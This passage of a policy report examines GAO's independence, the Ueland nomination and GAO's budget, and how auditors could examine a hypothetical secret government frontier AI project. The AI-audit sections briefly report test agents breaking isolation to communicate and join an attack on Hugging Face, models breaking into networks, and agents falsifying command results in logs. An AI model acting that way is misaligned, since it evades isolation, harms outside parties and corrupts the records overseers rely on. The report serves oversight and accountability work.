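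The Court left the removal rules in force, so the President still cannot dismiss a Comptroller General. But the decision prevents Congress from giving GAO executive powers. Congress could not, for example, let the Comptroller General shut down a secret program that failed an audit.

The White House budget office (OMB) goes further and argues that GAO has no authority over the administration because it belongs to the legislative branch, as Heller reports in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026). *Bowsher* does not support so broad a claim, because it concerned cuts that the President was obliged to order, and an audit does not oblige the President to act.

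### The vacancy after Dodaro

Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended on December 29, 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, GAO's chief operating officer, took over as acting head. The law lets the Comptroller General designate a GAO official to act as head when the top two posts are empty, and nobody has filled the deputy's post since the 1970s. *The changing of GAO's guard*, written by a former GAO lawyer for the watchdog group CREW, stresses that the President has no say in this choice.

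CREW had reason to worry about interference, because in 2025 President Trump fired the Librarian of Congress and tried to fire the Register of Copyrights, who also works in the legislative branch. A federal appeals court let the register stay while she challenged her removal. Dodaro served out his full term, so nobody has tested GAO's protection against removal in the same way. An acting head may be easier to remove, because the removal rules name only the Comptroller General and the deputy.

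Under Brown, GAO has continued to publish findings that the administration dislikes. In September 2026 it reported on the agencies that had withheld DOGE records. The same month it found that the President had broken the law by canceling $810 million in spending without Congress's approval. Acting heads ran GAO for at least two years in each of its previous two vacancies, so there was no pressing need to fill the post.

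In December 2025 Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, said it would be a mistake to choose someone very active in politics to head the GAO (Morley, *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head*, 2025). Almost a year passed without a nominee. After Republicans lost their Senate majority in the November 2026 elections, Paul scheduled a confirmation hearing for November 19 before anyone had announced the candidate (Krawzak, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, 2026).

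On November 16 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management. Ueland had been chief of staff to a Republican Senate majority leader, staff director for the Republicans on the Senate Budget Committee and Trump's director of legislative affairs. He knew both branches well, but he came from OMB, with which GAO had its most serious dispute. GAO had found 12 cases in which OMB broke the 1974 law on impoundment, the withholding of money that Congress has appropriated. OMB's director, Russell Vought, has said that GAO "shouldn't exist".

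### The dispute over the commission

Ueland's defenders argue from the text of the law, which lets the President appoint and the commission only recommend. RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026), a conservative commentary, adds that the law does not explicitly require the commission to agree unanimously or across party lines. It also cites a report that the six Republican members sent the White House the names of Ueland and two others, a medical equipment executive and a longtime congressional aide. If that is right, Trump chose from a list that a majority of the members had approved.

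The last two Comptrollers General, Dodaro and David Walker, argued in *Fortune* that the law requires the commission to "jointly develop and transmit" a list of candidates. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* quotes them as saying that every appointment since 1980 had followed that process. The statute does not contain the word "jointly", however, and neither man was chosen from a list both parties had agreed on. In the 1990s each party sent President Clinton its own list, according to National Taxpayers Union's *Selecting the Next Comptroller General*, a guide written with POGO, and Clinton picked Walker from the Republican one. In 2010 the Democratic members sent a list without Republican agreement, and President Obama chose Dodaro from it.

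The critics have a better argument about how those presidents used the lists. Clinton took a name from the other party's list, and Obama passed over a candidate whom Republicans considered too partisan and chose Dodaro, whom the Senate confirmed by unanimous consent. In 2026 the commission never met, according to Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on Paul's committee, and Democratic leaders complained that Paul had given them less than 24 hours to submit names. It is doubtful that six members who submit names without meeting are acting as the commission. Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, gave a fair summary when he said the White House seemed to have followed the letter of the law but perhaps not its entire spirit.

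### Ueland's pledges and the Senate

At his hearing, Ueland said he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody" and promised to use his own judgment. Unlike Vought, he supported GAO's continued existence, and he said his experience at OMB would help the agency. He also promised to resist interference and to consult GAO's lawyers about when to recuse himself, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026).

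These pledges offer some assurance, because after confirmation Ueland would need nothing from the President and could stay until 2041. A person's earlier job also does not determine how he will behave in a new one. Walker, whom Republicans had proposed, sued a Republican vice president.

Ueland was less reassuring about impoundment. He had chosen not to read GAO's findings against his own office, to avoid prejudging them, and wrote that he was "not conversant" with the legal questions. He suggested that Congress or the courts should clarify the President's power to withhold money, but under the 1974 law the Comptroller General is the official who can take the question to court. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury* reports that Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, called Ueland's connection with Vought "troubling" for that reason.

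Recusal would be difficult too. GAO had about two dozen inquiries open into the administration's spending, and OMB is involved in every department's budget. GAO has no deputy, so if Ueland stepped aside, a subordinate would have to decide whether to confront Ueland's former colleagues.

More than 20 former inspectors general opposed the nomination, and 540 former GAO employees signed a letter against the rushed process. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* reports that Paul's committee approved Ueland 8 to 7 on December 1, 2026, with every Republican in favor and every Democrat against.

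The full Senate had not voted on Ueland by early December. Republicans wanted to confirm a large group of nominees in a single vote before Democrats took over in January. According to Heckman's *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (2026), Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, kept Ueland out of that group, so Ueland needs a separate vote. Senator Lisa Murkowski, another Republican, had no objection to him personally but did not want the Senate to ignore its own law on the selection process. John Curtis of Utah had worried that the choice was too partisan, but Ueland's assurances won him over, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026).

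Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, promised to use the traditional bipartisan process once his party controlled the chamber. If the Senate confirms Ueland first, Democrats could hardly remove him while Trump can veto a joint resolution. Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026) cites Bobby Kogan of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, who pointed out that they could remove him in 2029 if they then held both chambers and the presidency. They would still need one of the grounds in the statute, though one of these, "inefficiency", is a loose term. A removal soon after a change of president would also greatly weaken the protection that the 15-year term gives later Comptrollers General.

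### Budget and staff

Congress can also put pressure on GAO through its budget. For fiscal year 2026, GAO asked for $933.9 million. House members tried to cut its funding nearly in half and to bar it from suing over impounded money unless Congress approved, according to Roll Call's *Legislative Branch hearing sidesteps last year’s drama* (2026). Both attempts failed, and GAO received $811.9 million, the same as the year before.

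The House Appropriations Committee tried again in May 2026, proposing a 25 percent cut for fiscal year 2027 and a similar limit on lawsuits. The limit suggests that the committee wanted to do more than save money. It would apply only to suits under the 1974 impoundment law, so GAO could still sue over withheld records. In November the Senate's Republican appropriators proposed $860 million, the amount GAO had requested, and left out the limit. The two chambers had not agreed by mid-November, and temporary funding was due to run out on December 11.

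Even the full $860 million would leave GAO with fewer people. The table shows the figures Brown (2026) gave House appropriators in *Fiscal Year 2027*. A full-time equivalent is one full-time job, or several part-time jobs that add up to one.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | $811.9 million | $811.9 million | $860.1 million |
| Receipts, reimbursements and supplemental funds | $111.7 million | $91.4 million | $50.3 million |
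| Total | $923.6 million | $903.3 million | $910.3 million |
| Full-time equivalents | 3,556 | 3,353 | 3,210 |

The appropriation would rise by $48.2 million, but GAO's other funds would fall by $41.1 million, so the total would grow by less than 1 percent. That increase would not cover higher pay and health insurance costs. GAO's workforce would be 10.2 percent smaller than at the end of fiscal year 2024. Staff costs make up about four-fifths of the budget, so the House committee's cut would have forced much larger staff reductions.

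GAO has reduced its staff mostly by encouraging people to leave. More than 120 employees accepted early retirement or a buyout in a first round of offers, and about 45 more had applied in a second round by March 2026, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*. Brown told the appropriators that GAO might take longer to start audits. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that the agency hired only 48 new staff, excluding interns, in fiscal year 2025 and plans to fill only the most essential vacancies. GAO also projected that 36 percent of its senior executives and 20 percent of its supervisory analysts would be eligible to retire by the end of fiscal year 2026.

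GAO does not say how many of the people who left had security clearances or technical training. Voluntary departures are risky for a specialized workforce because the agency cannot easily choose who leaves. An engineer who understands a secret weapon can probably find better-paid work with a contractor, and GAO would then have to find a replacement with the same skills and get that person cleared for the same compartments. GAO still lists national security and emerging technology among its 2027 priorities, but with hiring nearly frozen, it will have trouble adding expertise in a new field.

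### Independence when nobody can check the audit

If GAO publishes a weak report on a public program, reporters and outside experts have a fair chance of noticing. The few members of Congress who can read a classified audit can't show it to an outside expert, so they have to trust GAO much more.

The 540 former employees warned that if one party came to see GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". GAO can answer that suspicion in a public dispute by pointing to its evidence. If the dispute is about a secret program, a member of Congress who distrusted the Comptroller General could reject a sound warning, and the program's supporters could cite a favorable report that outsiders could not test.

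The greater danger may be that GAO quietly makes an audit less demanding. A Comptroller General who wanted to avoid a fight could accept a briefing in place of test data, or choose not to send a demand letter after a refusal. If the program were secret, the public would not learn of either decision.

GAO's internal safeguards are weakest against misconduct by its head, the Comptroller General. The agency's inspector general investigates internal misconduct, but the Comptroller General appoints the inspector general and can dismiss them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. Career auditors could object to a softened report, but they cannot take their objections to the press if the material is classified.

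Congress could limit the Comptroller General's discretion by passing a law that orders an audit of a secret program and specifies which questions the auditors must answer and which committees receive the report. Congress would still depend on the Comptroller General to press for the records.

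## What an audit of a secret AI project would have to examine

A law that ordered an audit of a secret AI project would have to specify what the auditors should examine. Spending and security are familiar subjects for auditors, but the model's behavior would be harder to examine, because a frontier model learns it in training and its builders have no blueprint that shows what it learned. GAO's access to the evidence would depend on which agency ran the project and whether a company held the records.

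### What is publicly known

In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes of AI tools for uses from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. All four agreements provide for the company and the department to exchange information, and one document covers OpenAI's work on a classified network.

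OpenAI agreed to that work in February 2026, just after the department fell out with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). In May the department announced similar agreements with seven companies and then added Oracle. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that newer suppliers now get onto secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. Officials did not explain in detail how the military would use the tools, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that by September officials were describing early deployments of frontier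 models tuned for the military.

In all these cases the government buys companies' models or has them adapted. A secret government project to train its own frontier model is hypothetical. Outsiders might not notice one, and even ordinary AI contracts are becoming harder to follow. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that the administration has been phasing out anonymous access to the main public database of federal contracts.

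### One project in four places

Suppose the government spends two years training such a model in secret. It assembles a large cluster of AI chips, trains the model on public and classified data, and adapts it to plan military operations and analyze intelligence. A Senate committee with jurisdiction asks GAO whether the government got what officials promised for the money, whether the model is secure, and whether it behaves as officials told Congress it would.

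The table compares GAO's position in four places where the project might be run. It follows GAO's reading of section 716, the statute on its access to records. The three bars are the situations in which that statute rules out a lawsuit.

| Host | Records GAO could request | Records GAO could sue for | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department special access program | All except those on unvouchered spending | The same records, unless one of the three bars applies | The program office; the President, by designating the work as intelligence |
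| CIA | All except those on unvouchered spending | None that relate to activities the President designates as intelligence | The CIA's director; the President |
| Energy Department laboratory | The department's records; the laboratory operator's, if its contract has an audit clause | The department's, unless a bar applies; the operator's, by subpoena | The Secretary of Energy; the operator, for records outside the clause; the President |
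| Company under contract | The agency's records; the company's, if the contract has an audit clause | The agency's, unless a bar applies; the company's, by subpoena | The company, for records outside the clause; a contracting official, by waiving the clause; the President |

GAO would have a fairly strong case for access at the Defense Department, because training a general-purpose model for military planning is not obviously a foreign intelligence activity. The program office could still keep auditors off its access list. If GAO sued, it would face the doubts about its standing that *Walker v. Cheney* raised.

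The project could become an intelligence project without leaving its department. ICD 114, the 2011 directive on GAO's access to intelligence information, applies to any office that the President designates as part of the intelligence community. Under ODNI's text, the DNI and a department head can also jointly designate an office. If national intelligence money then paid for any of the work, the directive's limits on GAO's access would apply.

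The CIA could run the project as part of its normal work, since Hinton listed the research and development of technical systems among its functions. GAO would claim the records on hiring and purchasing. The CIA would probably reply that the model's training and tests reveal analytical techniques, or sources and methods. Its director could withhold even the chip invoices from GAO by paying for the chips from the certified account.

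An Energy Department laboratory might be the easiest of the three government hosts for GAO to audit. Section 716 applies to the department, as it does to every federal agency, and only the department's intelligence office belongs to the intelligence community. But contractors operate most of the laboratories, so GAO might need an audit clause in the contract to see records that the contractor keeps for itself. If the project had trained its model on nuclear weapons data, the auditors would also need "Q" clearances.

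### Records that belong to a company

If a company trained the model, GAO could ask the agency for whatever the company had delivered, such as invoices and test reports. Open models would make this easier because the agency could hold a complete copy, whereas it may hold very little if the model is proprietary. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that the Nvidia models in the May agreements are open to inspection and modification.

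GAO can see records that the company keeps only if the contract has a clause allowing it. The U.S. Code requires such a clause in contracts that the Defense Department awards without sealed bids, with some exceptions. The department would almost certainly award a secret AI contract that way. The department's own auditors, the Defense Contract Audit Agency, can subpoena contractors' records, but they work for the executive branch. Another provision of the U.S. Code exempts some contracts under $7.5 million with small or unconventional contractors from the department's record checks, but not from GAO's.

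GAO's clause covers only records that relate directly to the contract. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), a case about drugs the government had bought at fixed prices, the Supreme Court let GAO see records of Merck's direct costs, but not of research, marketing and other general costs that Merck had not charged to the contracts. An AI company that trained a model with its own money and then sold the government access could argue that GAO cannot see its training records for the same reason. It would have a much weaker objection if the government had paid for the training.

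If a company refuses to hand over records, the Comptroller General can subpoena them and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Section 716 allows this only for records that GAO already has a right to see by law or by agreement, so a subpoena can't make up for a missing audit clause. The three bars apply to subpoenas too, so the President could protect the company's records as well as the agency's by designating the project as foreign intelligence.

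### Other transaction agreements

The department's 2025 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "other transactions", flexible contracts exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. Officials can tailor the terms to each project, which helps attract companies that find the government's standard terms too complex and costly, according to GAO. The department's use of these agreements has grown significantly, but GAO and the department's inspector general found that poor data limited what the department knew about them.

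Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, a prototype agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must let the Comptroller General examine the records of every party and of any other organization that helps carry it out. The Defense Department adopted a rule to this effect in 2001 (Federal Register, 2001).

The requirement does not apply to a company that signed no other agreement giving a government body audit access in the previous year. If the company's only government agreements that year were other transactions or cooperative agreements, GAO may see only the types of records that those agreements opened to the government. Both limits can apply to one part of a company, so a company might use a new subsidiary to keep auditors out of a secret project. GAO's right to examine records also ends three years after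 the final payment, so it could lose access if Congress learned of the project late.

The head of the contracting office can waive the clause on the ground that it would not be in the public interest. The waiver takes effect only if that official notifies Congress and the Comptroller General, with reasons, before entering into the agreement. This would be an unusual safeguard for a secret project, because the department would have to reveal the agreement to keep auditors out of it.

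More expensive agreements need approval from more senior officials, as the table shows. At three defense agencies, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the director approves prototype agreements in both price ranges.

| Type of agreement | Expected cost | Who must approve it in writing | Notice to the defense committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Over $100 million, up to $500 million | Head of the contracting office | None required |
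| Prototype | Over $500 million | The agency's senior procurement executive | At least 30 days before |
| Follow-on production | Over $100 million | A senior acquisition or research official, or an agency director | When the official uses the authority |

A $200 million agreement can go ahead without notice to Congress. Training a frontier model from scratch could well cost more than $500 million, in which case the defense committees would get 30 days' warning unless officials divided the work into smaller agreements.

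Officials may misapply the threshold if they compare the wrong figure with it. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists the potential value of OpenAI's prototype agreement as $1,999,999, or about one percent of the announced ceiling. An official using that figure might conclude that the agreement needed no GAO clause, even though the clause would be mandatory if the ceiling were used. GAO could settle the question by reading the agreement and its amendments.

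### Spending and computing power

In the hypothetical project, GAO would begin with contracts, invoices and delivery records for the chips, which its accountants could trace as they would for any weapon. To find out what the chips did, the auditors would also need electricity bills and the logs that record which jobs ran on which machines. An engineer who knew large computing clusters could compare the two to estimate whether the project had used its computing power as it claimed or had trained a second model without reporting it. An ordinary audit team could do this part of the work with one or two such engineers.

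### Protection of the weights

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to develop it. Auditors would want a list of everyone who can copy the weights, the logs of who had opened them, and the results of security testers' attempts to break in. They would also inspect the building. GAO audits computer security regularly, so it already has most of the skills needed for this work.

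The model itself may also try to get past the barriers around it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate with each other, although the company meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A security audit of an AI project would therefore have to examine what the model can reach from inside those barriers, which most of GAO's existing checks were not designed to do.

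### Test results and incident reports

GAO can check that tests took place and that officials reported the results honestly. It would need the raw results, including tests that the model failed, and the record of who decided to proceed despite the failures. Judging whether the tests were adequate is harder, because a model can pass every test its builders chose and still do something dangerous that they didn't think to look for. To identify missing tests, GAO would need people who had designed such tests.

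Auditors would have reason to ask how the Pentagon checks AI models. DefenseScoop, a news site about military technology, asked the department's AI office whether and how it had checked the four companies' models before the 2025 awards, and did not get a full answer. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that proper testing takes significantly longer than those awards seemed to allow. She adds that the department had recently cut its operational test office in half.

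The department may instead rely on the companies to warn it. According to the 2025 contracts, frontier AI companies can help it understand the risks of upcoming models. Khlaaf calls this claim dubious in AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, and points out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during testing. The companies know their models best, but they also want to sell them. An auditor could ask for the warnings the companies gave and compare them with what happened.

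METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has urged companies to log cases of misbehavior systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If a secret project kept no such log, GAO could report that it was missing but would find it very hard to reconstruct the incidents.

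### The instructions the model follows

Developers usually write down how a model should behave, including which requests it should refuse, and then train it to follow those rules. They can add instructions when they deploy it. GAO could request the rules, the examples and scoring used in training, and any later instructions. Auditors with some technical help could check whether these materials matched each other and what officials had told Congress.

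The documents alone can't establish what the model learned. To find out, someone has to give it many requests, including ones its builders would not expect, and study the answers. This takes expertise in machine learning and permission to use a secret system, so an ordinary audit is not enough. Even if the model refused to help with illegal surveillance in a hundred tests, an expert would still ask whether it would help if the request were worded differently.

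The public disputes over military AI show why Congress might want such an audit. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* recounts that the Pentagon wanted to use models for "any lawful purpose", while OpenAI's contract bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. An auditor could compare such a limit with the model's actual behavior and with the uses officials approved.

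### Who may change the instructions

A model that behaves well today may behave differently after one more round of training. GAO would therefore need a list of everyone who can alter the model, its instructions or its filters, and a record of every change and who approved it. Auditors ask much the same questions about payment systems, so they can check most of this with ordinary methods, but an engineer would have to confirm that the record covered every way of making a change. Above all, GAO would need to find out whether one official could change the model's loyalties or limits without anyone else knowing.

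*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a dispute that an auditor could probably resolve quickly. One of the released contract documents asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase from the final agreement at OpenAI's request. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but GAO could ask both parties for the signed agreement and then check which version the engineers followed.

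If the company ran the model, it might be able to refuse a change that the government wanted. The administration has been trying to limit that power in civilian contracts too. According to Lawfare, a draft clause from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, would bar AI systems from refusing work because of a contractor's discretionary policies. In the hypothetical government project, there would be no company to object, and the program's managers could make the change. An audit might be the only outside check on the change.

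### GAO's own AI audits

GAO published an accountability framework for AI in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It groups questions for auditors and managers under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Much of it would be useful for a secret project, especially the questions about who is responsible for a system and how they monitor it after deployment. But the framework suits a system with a defined job better than a model that can write software, plan an operation and summarize intercepted messages. Auditors of such a model would first have to decide which uses to examine.

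More recently, GAO examined how four departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, buy AI. It recommended that each require officials to collect lessons from its AI purchases systematically, so that other agencies could use them. All four agreed. This ordinary management auditing would help an agency avoid repeating a bad contract, but it doesn't test whether the AI works safely. GAO's study of AI and cybersecurity examined the technology more closely but relied partly on industry reporting.

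GAO's published work is therefore better evidence that it can audit how agencies buy and manage AI than that it can evaluate a frontier model. Classified reports might change this assessment. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that even basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how safe they are is often hidden from Congress and the public.

### The METR inquiry of August 2026

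The investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides some of the best evidence of what skilled outsiders can learn from inside a frontier AI developer. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay them, but it supplied computing credits worth about $400,000.

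Wijk and colleagues had no legal right to any of this. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's plans to fix the problems. A committee would ask GAO about those things first. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

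OpenAI supplied the data, and the researchers could not search its systems themselves. On their first visit they worked with about 285 records. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually gave them a much larger set, and they revised their report substantially. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the episode shows the risk of relying on a sample chosen by the audited organization. GAO took the same risk with the FBI's case summaries in the 1970s. The researchers also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident.

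The records were not fully reliable, because in more than 7 percent of them agents had falsified the apparent result of at least one command. The cases the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot, but an auditor of an AI project can't assume that the system's logs are accurate. The researchers also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. These analysis agents made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. GAO could face the same problem in a secret project, where the only AI tool cleared for the material might be the model under audit.

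The researchers acknowledged that they depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they wrote that this had affected some of their judgments in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. A reader who commented on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, by law if necessary.

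METR's researchers had technical skill that GAO may lack, but they did not have GAO's legal right and freedom to choose its own questions. To examine a secret government project, they would also need clearances and the program's permission to enter.

### Whether auditors could keep pace

The most practical objection to such an audit is that the technology changes too quickly. In the 18 months that GAO spent on its DOGE audit, a developer could replace its model more than once, so GAO's report might describe a system no longer in use. An engineer who left an AI company to work at GAO could also fall behind the field within a few years, especially if the job kept her away from unclassified research.

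The METR inquiry suggests that outside scrutiny does not have to be so slow. The researchers reached their agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and published their report on August 26. They worked quickly by asking narrow questions, bringing their own expertise and accepting that they would miss some errors. GAO could not easily do all of this, because its standards require it to check its facts with the agency and verify its evidence. For a secret project, it would also have to wait for clearances and a security review.

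Much of what GAO would examine changes more slowly than the models. The building, the budget and the rules about who may copy the weights can stay the same through several generations of models. If one official acting alone can change a model's instructions, that weakness will probably remain when the next version arrives. An audit of the previous model's tests would also remain useful, since a project that ignored failed tests once may do so again.

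The objection is much stronger for the model's behavior. Test results can be out of date as soon as the developers retrain the model, and a late report can't stop them from deploying a dangerous version. But the project's managers and the department's testers face the same problem. If the technology is moving too fast for auditors to follow, Congress has reason to doubt assurances from officials who have had no more time to test the new version.

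## Ways to build audit and expert support for Congress

Congress could widen GAO's legal access to intelligence programs, order it to audit any secret AI project, pay it to hire AI engineers, open a new technology assessment office, or give the committees their own experts. Auditing a secret program requires a right to records, a way to enforce that right, clearances, technical skill and independence, and none of these options provides all five.

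The times in the table are rough estimates of how long Congress would wait for a first report, based on how long similar laws, clearances and studies have taken. Under every design, the program office could add to the delay by refusing to admit the people Congress sends.

| Design | Change in law | Who could block it | Time to a first report | Requirements left unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute on access to intelligence programs | Amend section 716 and override ICD 114 | The President; the intelligence committees | Five years or more | Clearances; technical skill |
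| Standing GAO audit | An order in an annual defense or intelligence bill | The President; the intelligence committees | Two to three years | Enforcement; technical skill |
| Cleared AI team in GAO | None, but it needs money | Appropriators; the Comptroller General; agencies that grant clearances | Two to three years | An undisputed right to intelligence records; enforcement |
| New technology assessment office | Money and a new board; amendments for a classified division | Appropriators; party leaders; agencies that grant clearances | Three to four years | An undisputed right to intelligence records; independence from Congress |
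| Experts attached to committees | None, but it needs committee money | The committee's chair; agencies that grant clearances | Six to 18 months | Independence |

### An enforceable right to intelligence records

Congress could start from S. 82, the failed 2007 bill on GAO's access to intelligence agencies. But a law that only reaffirmed GAO's authority would leave section 716's bar on lawsuits in place. The President could still prevent GAO from suing over a secret AI project by designating it as foreign intelligence.

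Congress would have to change that bar to make the right enforceable. It could require a certificate of harm instead, with an explanation to Congress, as section 716 already does for internal deliberations. The President could still withhold a record about the model's use in espionage, but would have to justify the refusal. The law could also tie GAO's lawsuits to a formal demand from a committee, because the judge in *Walker v. Cheney* gave weight to the lack of one.

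The White House would probably object that the Constitution lets the President protect national security secrets whatever a statute requires. This is partly right, because Congress can't abolish executive privilege and a court might side with the President over a particular file. But a certificate would give the President a way to claim the privilege for that file.

Because of *Bowsher v. Synar*, Congress probably could not let GAO cut off the project's money. But Congress could itself withhold part of the money until the agency head confirmed in writing that the auditors had the records.

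Without such a law, GAO depends on agencies' goodwill, which they can withdraw. Before the 2006 Winter Olympics in Turin, GAO asked the DNI's office and the National Counterterrorism Center for figures on security costs. GAO told the Senate in 2008 that both had refused, although it had received such figures for earlier Games.

The main difficulty is getting the law past the White House and the intelligence committees. Even the compromise directive of 2011 came almost five years after Akaka's first bill. A new statute would also not give GAO any engineers, so its auditors might gain access to test results they could not interpret.

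### What British and Canadian reviewers may see

According to HM Treasury's *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025), Britain's three intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which intercepts communications) each prepare full accounts every year. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office and is an officer of the House of Commons, audits all three sets. The agencies must give him all relevant information and unrestricted access to any employee from whom he needs evidence. The government doesn't publish these accounts, but the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, may read them.

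The public sees one combined statement for Britain's intelligence agencies. For 2024–25, it shows that they spent £5.2 billion in total but not how much each one spent. A separate committee of Parliament oversees the agencies' policies, administration and operations as well as their spending, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). Britain therefore has both an intelligence committee and an outside auditor, and has not treated them as rivals.

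The British auditor can also disclose that an agency has not satisfied him. According to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, he qualified his opinion on GCHQ's accounts for 2001–02 because he was "unable to obtain all the information and explanations" he needed about the value of certain assets. This alerted Parliament to the problem without revealing any secrets. The case also shows that an auditor may not get information he has a right to see.

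The National Audit Office may also examine value for money. In July 2003 it published *Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) New Accommodation Programme*, an audit of GCHQ's move to a new building with one of Europe's largest computer complexes. GCHQ at first did not consider everything that moving its technical systems would involve, and its estimate for that work rose from £40 million to £450 million. It cut the cost to £308 million by moving in stages and keeping part of an old site open until 2012.

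An outside auditor can therefore examine a large technical project at an intelligence agency and publish the results. But GCHQ's building and moving costs are much easier to audit than its interception of communications, and the published report is not evidence that the auditor has judged the quality of the interception work.

Canada gives some of this work to a review body rather than an auditor. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) examines whether the government's security and intelligence activities are lawful and reasonable. The 2019 act that created it entitles it to any information that a federal department holds, except cabinet confidences. A Canadian official therefore can't refuse an NSIRA request because the file concerns sources and methods, as American officials have done with GAO. NSIRA gives its classified reports to ministers and publishes an annual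 report and edited versions of its reviews.

### A standing audit ordered by law

Congress could order GAO to audit any secret frontier AI project every year, as it does with major weapon programs. The law would list the audit questions and name the committees that receive the classified report, such as the intelligence, armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. It would also have to define the project by its purpose and cost, because if it named only the Defense Department, officials could escape it by moving the work to the CIA.

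The annual defense bill is the best place for Congress to order an audit, since the President would have to veto the whole bill to stop it. The order would also make the audit mandatory, so a cautious Comptroller General could not quietly decline to begin it.

GAO would still have to know that the project existed. In February 2022 an official at Britain's Ministry of Defence accidentally emailed the details of about 18,700 Afghans who had applied for resettlement in Britain, many of whom had worked with British forces. The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) describes what followed. The ministry discovered the breach in August 2023 and asked for a court order against publicity. The High Court barred anyone from disclosing the breach or the order itself. Ministers then set up a secret resettlement scheme, which the ministry later expected to cost about £850 million.

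The National Audit Office was auditing the ministry's accounts all this time. WiredGov, a site that republishes government news, reports that the ministry told one of the office's audit directors that there was a secret matter. But the ministry did not brief the office on the breach until the court lifted the order in July 2025, according to Airforce Technology, a trade publication. The office published its report on the scheme seven weeks later. The report set out the basic facts, but the office had reviewed the cost figures without auditing them.

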